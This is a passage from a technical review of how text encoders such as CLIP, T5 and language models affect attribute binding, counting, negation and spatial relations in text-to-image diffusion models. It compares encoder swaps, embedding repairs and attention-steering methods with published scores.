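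Averaging the layers raised Mistral's score across all prompts from 0.675 to 0.769 without changing the model's weights. This improvement was almost as large as the one from replacing CLIP with T5 (0.622 to 0.741). Averaging made almost no difference for T5. Wang and colleagues suggest that the last layers of a language model specialise in predicting the next word. Those layers may discard details that matter for a picture, or keep them in a form that is harder for the generator to use.

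When single layers of Mistral were used, the 15th, a middle layer, scored 0.725, and layer 0 scored only 0.375. Layer 0 appears to be the word vectors before any processing, and in Mistral these contain no information about word order. The U-Net's cross-attention also ignores order, so the layer-0 model would have worked from a literal bag of tokens. That model scored 0.372 on attributes and 0.339 on spatial relations, far below CLIP's 0.612 and 0.608.

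That is good evidence against the strict bag-of-words explanation, since a generator trained on CLIP's token embeddings does much better than one trained on an actual bag of words. Word order doesn't explain all of the difference, because layer 0 also scored just 0.499 on scenes. Raw vectors don't join word pieces into words, and their scale may make them harder to learn from.

### Is contrastive training to blame?

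The best encoder in the study makes contrastive training look less suspicious. bge-Gemma2 is an embedding model, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to summarise a text in a single vector, usually by contrastive training on pairs of texts. If training for such a summary necessarily ruined the token embeddings, embedding models should do worse than the language models they came from. With the last layer only, the overall scores were:

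| Original language model | Score | Embedding model made from it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 0.710 | bge-Gemma2 | 0.737 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.675 | sfr-Mistral | 0.710 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.683 | gte-Qwen2 | 0.482 |

Of the three fine-tuned language models, two improved and one got much worse. The outcome seems to depend on how each model was fine-tuned, and perhaps on what it had learned beforehand. CLIP differs from all three because it learned from short image captions and was never trained as a language model.

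CLIP's disadvantage is also partly due to its size. Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters, four times as many as CLIP, scored 0.655 overall, not much above CLIP's 0.622. Larger versions of the same language model usually scored higher, but the gains were uneven. On negation, Gemma2 improved from 0.442 to 0.544 when it grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters, while Qwen2 stayed at about 0.55 when it grew from 1.5 to 7 billion.

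CLIP was at a further disadvantage in training. Wang and colleagues used a language model to lengthen the captions, which could push them past CLIP's 77-token limit. When that happened, part of the image had no text describing it.

A language model, Gemma2-9B, also expanded each test prompt before any of the encoders received it. This gave every encoder, including CLIP, some help with interpretation, so the gap between the encoders might be wider or narrower on the original short prompts.

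The size of the gap depends heavily on the judge. When Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with CLIP-FlanT5, VQAScore's original model, T5's overall lead over CLIP shrank from 0.119 to 0.034, and bge-Gemma2's lead over T5 shrank from 0.048 to 0.006. They reasonably prefer GPT-4o because the older judge barely distinguishes between similar models. Still, I trust the ranking of CLIP below T5 much more than any estimate of the gap between them.

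A similar problem arises with guidance, a setting that strengthens the prompt's influence on each denoising step. Wang and colleagues used the same strength for all the models, but found that changing it can affect the score more than changing the encoder. An encoder that works best at another strength would look worse than it is.

### Small encoders and random vectors

*Scaling Down Text Encoders of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that shrinking T5 mostly doesn't bring the errors back, which suggests that T5's advantage doesn't come mainly from its size. A series of smaller T5 encoders was trained to replace T5-XXL in FLUX, using the image generator itself to guide the training. T5-base, which is 50 times smaller than T5-XXL and about the size of CLIP's text encoder, kept T5-XXL's performance on visual appeal and "semantic understanding". The smaller encoders were also tested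 on written text, but the paper doesn't include it in this claim, which fits the result from Stable Diffusion 3.

This seems to contradict Imagen, where larger T5s did better, but the encoders were trained differently. Saharia and colleagues used each T5 without further training, while the small encoders for FLUX were trained using the generator to supply the information it needs. A small encoder can apparently represent most of the information FLUX uses, even if training on text alone doesn't teach it to. The overall score doesn't separate binding, counting and negation, so it could hide a loss in one of them.

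Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, went further and removed the pretrained encoder altogether. They trained small diffusion transformers to draw two coloured shapes from prompts such as "red square above and to the left of blue circle". The text came in one of three forms:

- T5-XXL embeddings.
- A fixed random vector for each token, plus a signal for its position.
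- The same random vectors without positions.

The generator learned binding and spatial relations well from either T5 or random vectors with positions, though it learned faster from T5. Without positions, it had only a bag of words and did much worse on both.

So an encoder with no knowledge of language can be enough, if it preserves word order and the generator learns the rest. The experiment is tiny, though. Its 96 test prompts cover every combination of the 12 possible object pairs and eight relations. With a realistic vocabulary, a generator that started from random vectors would have to learn the meaning of every word from captioned images.

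T5 also had a drawback, since adding one filler word to the prompt made the generator's accuracy collapse. Wang, Fan and Pan found that this generator took both the relation and the object's properties from a single token, where T5 had already combined them. They suggest that the text encoder may be the bottleneck for spatial relations in real systems, and that improving it could matter more than changing the generator. The collapse gives this some support, but the random-vector model shows that a generator can also do the combining itself, so a better encoder isn't the only possible remedy.

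### Comparing released models

The text encoders in released models have changed a great deal since 2022. The table's entries for Imagen, eDiff-I and Stable Diffusion 3 agree with the papers that introduced those models. The other entries come from later papers by different groups.

| Model | Text encoder | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | CLIP | *oboro* |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders | *oboro* |
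| Imagen | T5-XXL | Saharia and colleagues |
| eDiff-I | T5-XXL and CLIP | *eDiff-I* |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | T5-XXL and two CLIP encoders | Esser and colleagues; Spingarn and colleagues |
| FLUX.1 schnell | T5-XXL, plus a pooled CLIP vector | Spingarn and colleagues |
| Playground v3 | Llama 3, several layers | Wang and colleagues |
| Sana, Lumina-Next | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | Wang and colleagues |
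| Lumina-Image 2.0 | Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | *oboro* |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | Qwen3 | Spingarn and colleagues |

It is tempting to line up these encoders with benchmark scores and credit the encoder for the progress. Spingarn and colleagues ran three of the models through GenEval with its original automatic judge:

| Model | Counting | Position | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 54.5 | 27.8 | 52.0 |
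| FLUX.1 schnell | 67.9 | 31.6 | 54.8 |
| FLUX.2 Klein-4B | 83.5 | 62.4 | 66.8 |

Position scores doubled between FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, when a language model replaced T5 and CLIP. Counting rose by 15.6 points, but it had already risen by 13.4 points between Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, which both use T5-XXL and CLIP, so a gain of about this size is possible without a new kind of encoder. Position scores did not rise comparably without one, which makes the language model a more plausible cause of their improvement. However, the generator and its training changed at the same time. GenEval's judge also rejects many correct images from recent models, so the true scores are probably higher.

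Training data is a large confound in comparisons like this. Imagen's generator was trained on about 860 million image-caption pairs and eDiff-I's on about a billion, while the controlled study by Wang and colleagues used 46 million. The wording of the captions probably matters too. If captions rarely include object positions or counts, a generator has little chance to learn what "left" or "five" should look like, whichever encoder it uses.

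Prompt rewriting is another. Kamath and colleagues measured a 22-point gain from it for FLUX.1-dev. A rewriter is usually a language model, so a system with CLIP and a good rewriter also has a language model interpreting the prompt, but before the encoder instead of inside it.

The models also differ in their type of generator. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive*, an evaluation on T2I-CompBench, FLUX performed about as well as OpenAI's DALL-E 3, while LlamaGen, which generates an image piece by piece, did worse. Bagel handles text and images in one network, with no separate frozen text encoder, but people accepted only 16.0% of its images on GenEval 2.

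Evidence from released models can still rule out CLIP as the only cause of the errors. FLUX.2-dev, which has no CLIP encoder, also gets many counts and positions wrong on GenEval 2.

### Which errors shrink

The controlled study is the best available comparison by type of error. Its raw scores are hard to compare across categories because CLIP starts from a different level in each, so the next table gives the share of CLIP's shortfall from a perfect score that each replacement removed. On attributes, for example, CLIP scored 0.612, a shortfall of 0.388. T5 scored 0.125 higher, which removed 32% of that shortfall.

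| Replacement for CLIP | Scene | Attributes | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Differentiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-XXL | 29% | 32% | 34% | 31% | 23% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 39% | 42% | 44% | 36% | 29% | 49% |
| bge-Gemma2, all layers | 43% | 45% | 44% | 46% | 45% | 55% |

With bge-Gemma2, attributes, spatial relations, scenes and counts all improve by almost the same share. If the main problem with CLIP were lost word order, attributes and spatial relations should improve much more than the other two. The similarity could be partly an artefact, because the judge scores the whole prompt and a prompt can have several tags. A counting prompt, for example, may score higher because its colours are now right. Even so, the pattern looks more like a general improvement in the text vectors than a repair of one defect.

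Differentiation is the exception, and it fits the bag-of-words explanation best, because a list of words is most ambiguous when a prompt describes two similar things with different properties. For instance, the generator drew a gorilla with robotic parts and no monkey when given only Mistral's last layer, but drew the gorilla and the mechanical monkey separately when given all layers. The broader "attributes" tag is a weaker test of binding, since it includes prompts such as a single red rose, where there is no other object that could wrongly get the color.

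I therefore expect a better encoder to help most with binding between similar objects. Spatial relations also improve, but the random-vector experiment shows that the generator can learn them without a pretrained encoder. Counting improves by about as much, although word order matters little for most counting prompts. The step from Stable Diffusion 3 to FLUX.1 suggests that other changes can improve counting just as much.

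The negation score depends more than any other on which language model replaces CLIP. T5 removed less of the shortfall in negation than in any other category in the table, and moving from T5 to bge-Gemma2 raised the negation score by 0.113, more than it raised the score in any other category. With the older judge, the gain was only 0.019, but still the largest of any category. So some language encoders seem to pass on "no" and "without" in a more usable form than others.

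That advantage can disappear in released models. FLUX.1-dev uses T5 and SDXL uses only CLIP, yet FLUX.1-dev did worse than SDXL on negation in the human evaluation by Hayes and colleagues.

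## Which repair works better, a changed embedding or a guided image generator?

Comparing text encoders usually requires retraining the image generator for each one. A repair keeps the trained model and either changes one thing during generation or adds one small part. Researchers have tried to repair attribute binding either by altering the embedding while the generator stays frozen, or by keeping the embedding and steering the generator's cross-attention towards the right words. Most of this work uses Stable Diffusion v1.4.

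### Where the embedding holds a colour

In "a green bench and a red car", CLIP's vector for "car" should take in more from "red" than from "green". Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, measured this inside the encoder. In a given layer, the contribution of token j to token i is

cont(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h a_h(i, j) · v_h(j) · W_h ‖

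where a_h(i, j) is the weight that attention head h gives to token j, v_h(j) is that token's value vector, and W_h maps the head's output back into the vector for token i. The attention weight alone would be misleading, because a large weight on a short vector adds little.

In CLIP's last layer, the second object took in more from the first object's colour than from its own in 65.7% of the colour prompts, compared with 1.5% for the language model Llama 3 8B. T5 also made fewer such errors than CLIP. But CLIP's rate averaged 18.7% over all 12 layers, or about 14% over the first eleven. So before the last layer, the second object usually draws more on its own colour, and its vector may already contain that colour by the time it reaches the last layer.

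Zarei and colleagues also corrected the attention by hand. In the last three layers, they stopped "car" from attending to "green" and adjusted the other attention links to match. The score on colour prompts rose by only 2.93%, and they consider misdirected attention a minor source of error.

Much of the colour information may be outside the word vectors. Stable Diffusion v1 always passes 77 vectors to the U-Net, so for "red chair" 73 of them are padding after the end marker. Because these come last, each can take in information from the whole prompt. In *Magnet*, Zhuang, Hu and Gao (2024) encoded an object with and without a colour word, then exchanged parts of the two embeddings, always leaving the colour word's own vector in place.

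| Case | Object's vector | End marker and padding | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | From the coloured phrase | From the coloured phrase | Colour present, but unusual combinations look like paintings |
| 2 | From the object alone | From the coloured phrase | Much the same |
| 3 | From the coloured phrase | From the object alone | Realistic, but unusual colours weak or missing |
| 4 | From the object alone | From the object alone | Realistic, with the colour missing even for "green car" |

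Colour seems to depend mostly on the end marker and padding, and less on the object's own vector. The object's vector does have some effect, since "green car" and "red cat" keep some colour in case 3 and lose it in case 4. Zhuang and colleagues then divided the end marker and padding into three groups. The colour came out properly when the first 24 vectors were from the coloured phrase. Taking the later groups from that phrase instead produced a pale green car or a cat with no visible red.

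The paper shows these results as sample images, without counts. *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)* (Chen, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for a similar test with objects instead of colours. They used 400 prompts such as "a cat and a dog" and hid all five word vectors from the U-Net. About 75% of the images still showed exactly one of the two animals, and 3% showed both. With nothing hidden, the figures were 66% and 12%.

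If the padding carries so much information, it is also a likely place for colours to get mixed. For a prompt with a bird and a car, Zhuang and colleagues found that the two nouns drew attention from separate regions of the image, while the padding vectors drew attention from both regions.

### Removing what the words pick up from each other

One remedy is to encode each noun phrase by itself. Feng, He and colleagues (2022), in *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis*, find the phrases with a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammar. For a prompt like "a red car and a green bench", they encode "a red car" separately and insert its vectors into the embedding of the full prompt, so the new vector for "car" cannot contain anything about the bench.

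Separate encoding hardly helps, although it should help a lot if mixing between words were the main cause of swapped colours. On three sets of prompts, human raters found correct binding in 56%, 49% and 51% of cases with separate encoding, compared with 59%, 48% and 53% for plain Stable Diffusion. A likely reason is that the end marker and padding still come from the full prompt.

Chen and colleagues tried the same idea on single words. In CLIP, the vector for "dog" in "a cat and a dog" can include information about "cat", but not the reverse. Stable Diffusion drew only the first animal in 46% of images and only the second in 20%. Reversing the order reversed the imbalance, so it comes from the order, not the animals. Chen and colleagues then replaced the vector for "dog" with the one from "a photo of a dog". The share of images with only the second animal rose from 20% to 30%, but the share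 with both fell from 12% to 7%. The information "dog" picks up from "cat" may therefore be partly useful, perhaps because it marks the dog as one of two animals.

Chen and colleagues attribute the imbalance to accumulation, with every later vector containing some information about the first animal. Their masking test doesn't fit this explanation well. With all the words hidden, the U-Net had little besides the end marker and padding, where the most information about the first animal should have accumulated. Yet it drew the second animal alone more often than the first alone (42% to 33%). The bias towards the first animal seems to come mainly from the word vectors.

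The paper's own, gentler repair adjusts each animal's vector to be more like its stand-alone version and less like the rest of the prompt. The ratio of images with only the first animal to images with only the second fell from 2.65 to 1.39, which the paper reports as a 125% improvement in balance. But the share of images with both animals rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%.

*Magnet* moves the object's vector towards the right colour instead of cleaning it. For "a red book and a yellow vase", the new vector for "book" is

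c_book + α · v⁺ − β · v⁻

where v⁺ is the change in the vector for "book" when "red" stands before it, and v⁻ is the change when "yellow" does. Zhuang and colleagues average both over five similar objects, because an estimate from one object can be poor. The strengths α and β depend on how far the last padding vector for "red book" has drifted from the end marker. The method needs no training and adds about 3% to the running time.

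Making α and β negative swapped the objects' colours. So changing the word vectors is enough to control which object gets which colour, even though much of the colour information is in the padding.

### Finding an embedding that works

Zarei and colleagues asked whether the frozen U-Net could do better with any embedding at all. For each prompt they collected 30 images that showed the scene correctly. Starting from CLIP's embedding, they then looked for

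c* = argmin_c E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖²

This is the usual training loss, but only the embedding c changes. T2I-CompBench's automatic binding score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

An embedding optimised for one prompt is no use for the next, so they also trained a linear map that applies to every prompt. The simpler version changes each token vector separately:

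c′_i = Wᵀc_i + b

For Stable Diffusion v1.4, the single-token map W has about 590,000 entries, the same number as the map Koishigarina and colleagues used to restore CLIP's matching. A second version computes each new vector from five neighbouring tokens and has about 2.9 million entries. Both maps raised scores on prompts outside their training data. The colour score rose from 0.377 to 0.484 with the single-token map and to 0.538 with the five-token map. Fine-tuning all of CLIP reached only 0.517.

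The five-token map worked slightly better when Zarei and colleagues applied it only to the vectors for nouns, adjectives and the end marker rather than to every vector. It also kept most of its benefit when they switched it off after the first fifth of the noise schedule, which suggests that the scene's layout forms early.

The visual question-answering model that scored the results had also ranked the candidate training images, and the top 30 of 210 for each prompt were used for training. Some of the improvement could therefore be a better fit to how that model scores images. But a different automatic score also rose, from 0.66 to 0.75, and people preferred the images made with the five-token map in 52% of comparisons, against 35% for the original. So the benefit is real, though probably smaller than the main score suggests.

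### Steering the cross-attention

The other kind of repair works on attention maps. For each word w, the map A_w records how much attention each image region gives to that word. At each of the steered denoising steps, the method computes a loss from the maps and shifts the noisy grid z in the direction that lowers it:

z ← z − η ∇_z L

The text encoder, the embedding and the U-Net's weights all stay the same.

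*Attend-and-Excite* (2023) targets missing objects. Its loss is

L = max_n (1 − max_i A_n[i])

where n runs over the nouns and i over the image regions. For each noun, the inner maximum finds the region that attends to it most. The outer one picks the noun whose best region is weakest, so each shift strengthens the most neglected object. The loss contains nothing about colours.

SynGen, from Rassin, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic Binding in Diffusion Models*, does include them. A parser first finds which modifier belongs to which noun. In simplified form, the loss is

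L = Σ_(m,n) D(A_m, A_n) − mean D(A_m or A_n, A_u)

where (m, n) is a pair such as "red" and "book", u is a word outside the pair, and D is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Lowering the loss brings the maps of "red" and "book" together and drives both away from "yellow" and "vase".

With SynGen, people found correct binding in 95% of cases on the first of the three prompt sets, up from 59%. On the other two sets, the rate rose from 48% to 75% and from 53% to 64%. Wrong binding on the first set fell from 69% to 24%. The rates for right and wrong binding add up to more than 100%, so some images must have counted as both, for example when red lands on the book and also leaks onto the vase.

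Chen and colleagues tested both methods on their animal prompts, which have no colours to bind. The share of images with both animals rose from 14.5% to 34.0% with Attend-and-Excite and to 52.0% with SynGen. Adding their embedding repair raised the share by another 1.0 point with Attend-and-Excite and 4.5 points with SynGen. They checked the images with an object detector, whose results matched human judgments on 81% of images.

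### The scores side by side

In *CCG Diffusion* (2026), Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues reran several older methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with T2I-CompBench's 300 test prompts per category. Their scores for the unmodified model are close to those of Zarei and colleagues, so the two sets of results can be roughly compared. In this table, the results for the linear maps and the optimised embeddings come from Zarei and colleagues, and the rest come from Yamaki and colleagues.

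| Repair | Help beyond the prompt | Colour | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.379 | 0.417 | 0.360 |
| Noun phrases encoded separately | Parser | 0.359 | 0.399 | 0.360 |
| Linear map, one token | Training images | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.431 |
| Linear map, five tokens | Training images | 0.538 | 0.567 | 0.453 |
| Attend-and-Excite | List of nouns | 0.576 | 0.611 | 0.480 |
| SynGen | Parser | 0.715 | 0.680 | 0.489 |
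| Embedding optimised for each prompt | Correct images of the same scene | 0.751 | 0.725 | 0.587 |

Among the methods a user could apply to a new prompt, SynGen does best, most clearly on colour. The five-token map comes close to Attend-and-Excite and slightly beats it on Stable Diffusion 2, where Zarei and colleagues measured colour scores of 0.650 for the map and 0.640 for Attend-and-Excite. Embedding optimisation scores highest overall, but it first needs correct pictures of the scene it is meant to draw.

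The binding score is low whenever an object is missing, so a low score can reflect either a missing object or a binding error. Zhuang and colleagues had people count objects and colours separately, on 240 prompts with ten images each. The colour rate seems to cover only the objects that appeared, since for *Magnet* it is higher than the object rate. If so, multiplying the two rates gives the share of requested objects that appeared in the right colour.

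| | Requested objects present (%) | Right colour, if present (%) | Present in the right colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4 | 65.8 | 59.1 | 39 |
| Noun phrases encoded separately | 64.0 | 63.9 | 41 |
| *Magnet* | 68.6 | 74.0 | 51 |
| Attend-and-Excite | 84.6 | 66.2 | 56 |

*Magnet* is better at colours, but Attend-and-Excite is better overall because it leaves out fewer objects. However, Attend-and-Excite takes twice as long as plain Stable Diffusion, and Zhuang and colleagues show that some of its pictures have obvious artefacts.

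These repairs do not make an old model equal to a new one. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (Lee, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports results on RareBench, a test of unusual combinations scored by GPT-4o. SynGen averaged 44.1, compared with 33.9 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 61.5 for Stable Diffusion 3 with no repair. Newer models also leave less to repair. The five-token map raised the colour score of Stable Diffusion 3 only from 0.816 to 0.821.

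### The same repairs on a newer model

Yamaki and colleagues also adapted the steering methods to Sana, which uses the language model Gemma 2 as its text encoder and a diffusion transformer as its generator. Without repair, Sana scores 0.680 on colour. SynGen raises this to 0.802, which removes 38% of the shortfall from a perfect score, compared with 54% on Stable Diffusion. Attend-and-Excite removes 32% of the shortfall on Stable Diffusion but only 3% on Sana. Neglected objects probably account for a smaller share of colour errors in Sana than in Stable Diffusion. Encoding noun phrases separately lowers Sana's score to 0.476.

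Their method, CCG Diffusion, combines a changed prompt with steering. Its parser uses combinatory categorial grammar, which gives each word a category that specifies what it can combine with, so the parser can identify directly that "blue" modifies "banana". The steering extends an earlier method, Predicated Diffusion, which treats attention values as degrees of truth. "Blue banana" becomes the statement that a region is blue if and only if it is part of the banana, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that statement's degree of truth.

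For prompts with two described objects, CCG Diffusion adds three things:

- A prefix to the prompt, such as "On the left side, a blue banana. On the right side, a green vase."
- A region loss, which pushes each phrase's attention into its own half of the image.
- A boost, which makes the steering steps larger.

Yamaki and colleagues removed one at a time and measured how far the scores fell.

| Removed | Stable Diffusion: colour | Shape | Texture | Sana: colour | Shape | Texture |
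|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | −0.021 | −0.035 | −0.016 | −0.065 | −0.044 | −0.022 |
| Region loss | −0.030 | −0.014 | −0.011 | −0.006 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Boost | −0.032 | −0.041 | −0.048 | −0.012 | −0.010 | −0.031 |

The region loss does worse in three comparisons on Sana, but none of these differences is statistically significant. Changing the text matters more on Sana, and steering matters more on Stable Diffusion. Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Gemma represents the placement instruction well enough for the generator to follow it, while CLIP doesn't, so steering has more errors to correct with CLIP.

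That is plausible, but the two models' prefix results differ widely only on colour. On shape and texture, they differ by less than 0.01. Sana also has a different generator, and the method steers all 20 of its denoising steps but only the first 25 of Stable Diffusion's 50. The experiment can't separate Gemma's effect from the effects of the generator and the steering.

A second test isolates word order better. "The boy looks at the girl with a telescope" has two readings, and CCG Diffusion rewrites the sentence to fit the one the user wants. If the girl should have the telescope, the prompt becomes "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at". If the boy should have it, the phrase about the telescope moves to the front. The two versions contain nearly the same words, so a model has to use their order to draw the right person holding the telescope. Without the rewriting, the share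 of images that matched the intended reading fell by 18.0 points on Sana and by 4.1 points on Stable Diffusion, where the drop was not significant. This difference is consistent with Stable Diffusion's text encoder, CLIP, passing on less usable information about word order than Sana's encoder, Gemma, although Stable Diffusion's U-Net might also be worse at using that information.

CCG Diffusion has separate losses for placement and counting. Removing the placement loss lowered the spatial score by 0.177 on Stable Diffusion and 0.122 on Sana. Removing the counting loss led to reductions of only 0.013 and 0.005, and the reduction on Sana was not significant. Placement evidently still needs steering even with a better encoder, such as Sana's.

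### From repair to cause

Zarei and colleagues conclude from their repair that CLIP's output is one of the main causes of binding errors. The optimised embeddings do show that the frozen U-Net can draw many of the scenes it had been getting wrong, so the errors in those scenes can't be explained by the generator being unable to put, for example, a red book beside a yellow vase.

But a better text encoder would not necessarily have produced such an embedding. An embedding for Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, and the optimisation adjusts them for a single prompt by comparing the U-Net's output with 30 correct images. The resulting embedding can store where the book tends to stand, how large the vase is and what the background looks like. The prompt contains none of these details, so no encoder could work them out from the text, though one could learn to fill in a typical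 layout.

The linear maps are a fairer test because they receive only CLIP's vectors when they are used. On colour, optimisation gained 0.39 and the five-token map gained 0.16, about two-fifths as much. A better encoder might close the remaining gap, or the gap might depend on information from the images. Even the map's gain isn't entirely a recovery of lost pairings. The term b adds the same vector to every token of every prompt, which could favour images of two large, separate objects whatever the prompt says. Some of the training images also came from SynGen, so the embedding repair was trained partly on pictures that attention steering had already corrected.

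The same repair also works on T5. Zarei and colleagues optimised an embedding for "a red book and a yellow vase" in a version of DeepFloyd, which uses T5-XXL, and raised the score from 0.435 to 0.912. Across 300 prompts, the five-token map raised that model's score from 0.464 to 0.516. If a successful embedding repair proved that the encoder was at fault, then T5 would be at fault as well as CLIP, and contrastive training couldn't explain both.

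Steering has the opposite weakness. SynGen corrects the image without changing the embedding, but it relies on a parser to match nouns with their modifiers. It needs only a separate vector for each word from the embedding, so in principle it could work on a position-tagged bag of words. *Magnet* and CCG Diffusion also rely on parsers, and *Magnet*'s cannot find the pair in "a streetlight that is green".

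Attend-and-Excite is more informative, because it works from a list of nouns, which doesn't include which colour belongs to which object. On Stable Diffusion it still achieves 59% of SynGen's improvement in colour. Some of that improvement comes from drawing objects that were missing, but their colours have to come from the original embedding and the generator. Raters in the *Magnet* study judged the colour correct for about two-thirds of the objects. That suggests a limited amount of usable pairing between colours and objects, since a generator choosing at random between the two colours in the prompt would be right half the time.

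Both repairs can succeed because binding depends on how well the embedding and the generator fit together, and changing either one can improve the fit, whichever is at fault. Zarei and colleagues come close to this view when they describe the problem as poor alignment between CLIP's output and the U-Net. The swapped colours in *Magnet* show that its method can impose either pairing on demand, so its success reveals little about what the picture would have needed without it.

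A better test would apply the same repair to two generators with the same design and training images but different text encoders. If SynGen helped the CLIP version much more than the T5 version, because the T5 version already got the colours right, that would suggest the CLIP encoder was the source of the colour errors. Wang, Ge and colleagues trained suitable models to compare twelve encoders, but they did not test attention-steering methods such as SynGen on them.

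## Can the image generator work out the structure from word order alone?

The encoder swaps and the repairs leave open how much of a sentence's structure the text encoder must supply to the image generator. The generator may need only the words and their order. Two groups tested this in 2026. Wang, Fan and Pan trained small generators on word vectors that contained no context, while Spingarn and colleagues removed the context from the embeddings of already trained models such as FLUX.

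### Why attention can't see word order

In cross-attention, the prompt supplies the keys K and the values V. Reordering the tokens multiplies both by a permutation matrix P, which only rearranges their rows. Each image region then receives

softmax(Q(PK)ᵀ/√d) · PV = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · PᵀP · V = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The first step holds because a token gets the same weight wherever it stands in the list, and the second holds because PᵀP is the identity matrix. So every region receives the same vector as before, in every layer and at every denoising step. If two prompts contain the same words, and each word has the same vector in both, the generator turns the same starting noise into the same picture.

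Joint attention, in which text and image tokens attend to each other, has the same limitation unless the generator adds position signals of its own to the text. FLUX adds these signals only to the image. Its rotary encoding rotates each image token's query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position in the picture. All the text tokens get position zero, according to both *FreeFlux* (2025) and *Untwisting RoPE* (2026). FLUX can therefore get word order only from the text encoder's vectors.

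### A half and a quarter

Wang, Fan and Pan measured what happens when the text input lacks word order. Their diffusion transformers receive the text only through cross-attention and generate images of one red and one blue shape in one of eight relations, such as "above" or "to the lower left of". Some of these models receive random word vectors, with or without position signals, scaled to about the same length as T5's vectors.

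Each model was scored on 264 prompts, with 50 images per prompt. Binding counts as right if exactly one shape in the image fits each description. The relation can count as right only if the binding is right. The last column gives the relation score when the prompts have "the" before the second object, wording that never appeared in the training captions.

| Text vectors | Binding | Relation | Relation with "the" added |
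|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 0.855 | 0.843 | 0.862 |
| Random, without positions | 0.415 | 0.207 | 0.207 |
| T5-XXL | 0.820 | 0.808 | 0.498 |
| CLIP (a large version) | 0.772 | 0.759 | 0.782 |

The scores without positions are almost exactly what random guessing would produce. The generator can still identify which shapes and colours to draw, and both shapes appear in 86% of the images. But it can't determine which shape is red, so it should get the binding right in about half of those images, for a score of 0.859 × 0.5 = 0.43. The measured score is 0.415. It also can't determine which object goes on top when the prompt says "above", which should halve the score again to 0.415 × 0.5 = 0.21. The measured score is 0.207.

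The model without positions did use the relation word. It still scored 0.192 on a stricter measure that requires exactly the right one of eight directions. It must have been lining the shapes up along the right axis and choosing at random only which shape went at which end.

With positions, the relation was right in 99% of the images that had the right binding (0.843/0.855). These vectors contain no information about grammar or word meanings, so the generator had to learn both from 10,000 captioned pictures, though there was little to learn with only three shapes, two colours and a few dozen phrases. It also needed enough layers. The relation score was 0.828 for a smaller model with six layers but 0.090 for the smallest, which had three.

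The training procedure described in the paper's appendix could undermine the binding result, because it always paints the first-named shape red. A generator trained this way could do the same and ignore the colour words. But it would then fail every test prompt like "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", so it couldn't have reached 0.855 on a balanced set. Either the actual training data was more varied than the appendix describes, or the generator learned to use the colour words anyway.

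The CLIP row doesn't fit the bag-of-words explanation well. A generator trained on CLIP's token embeddings scored 0.759 on relations, nearly four times as high as one trained on a real bag of words. This version of CLIP is one of the two that SDXL uses.

### Two circuits for the same task

The generators with random vectors and those with T5 reach similar scores in different ways. Wang, Fan and Pan traced how each type does this by examining individual attention heads, which compute attention separately and in parallel within a layer.

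With random vectors, the work happens in two stages:

1. A head in an early layer compares each location in the picture with the relation word. For "above", its attention is highest at the top of the picture and falls off smoothly towards the bottom. This happens at the very first denoising step, when the picture is still pure noise. The head's output marks the region where the first-named object should go.
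2. A head two layers later reads these marks and connects each marked region with the right shape word. It is most active from about the fourth to the eighth of the 14 denoising steps.

Removing the first head's access to the relation words lowered relation accuracy from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's access to the shape words lowered shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Doing the same to other heads made little difference. Wang, Fan and Pan also fed the first head's output directly into the second, along with the picture's position signals. The second head then attended to "square" in the marked region. Without the marks it showed only a weak pattern, so the second stage depends on the first.

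With T5, they found no such head for the relation words. Hiding those words from the generator barely affected the pictures, and neither did hiding the colour words. Hiding the second shape word lowered the scores for shape, binding and relation by 50%, and hiding the first lowered relation accuracy by 15%. T5 had evidently already written the relation into the vectors for the shapes, mostly the second one. (Hiding the end marker made everything fail, which is harder to interpret, because it disrupted the denoising itself.)

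They then estimated how that vector is put together, using a sum of four parts:

v(second shape word) ≈ v_shape2 + v_colour2 + v_shape1 + v_relation

The relation accounts for about 12% of the variation in T5's vectors for the second shape word. The generator passes all its text vectors through a small network, which raises this share to 21%, so the generator has learned to amplify the relation.

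Changing these parts can also move objects. For "blue circle is to the lower left of red square", Wang, Fan and Pan took the vector for "square", subtracted the part for "lower left" and added three times the part for "lower right". The objects moved accordingly and kept their shapes and colours. This is stronger evidence than the variance figures because it shows that the generator uses that part of the vector. They needed a factor of three, possibly because other tokens were still passing some of the original relation to the generator.

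The generator trained on CLIP works much like the one trained on T5. Hiding the relation word has little effect on its performance, but hiding the second shape word reduces it a lot. CLIP's vector for the second shape word must therefore contain the relation in a form that this generator could learn to use.

### The cost of one extra word

T5's shortcut is fragile. Adding "the" before the second object doesn't change the prompt's meaning, but it lowered the relation score from 0.808 to 0.498. The binding score rose from 0.820 to 0.894, so the drop came from placement rather than from wrong shapes or colours.

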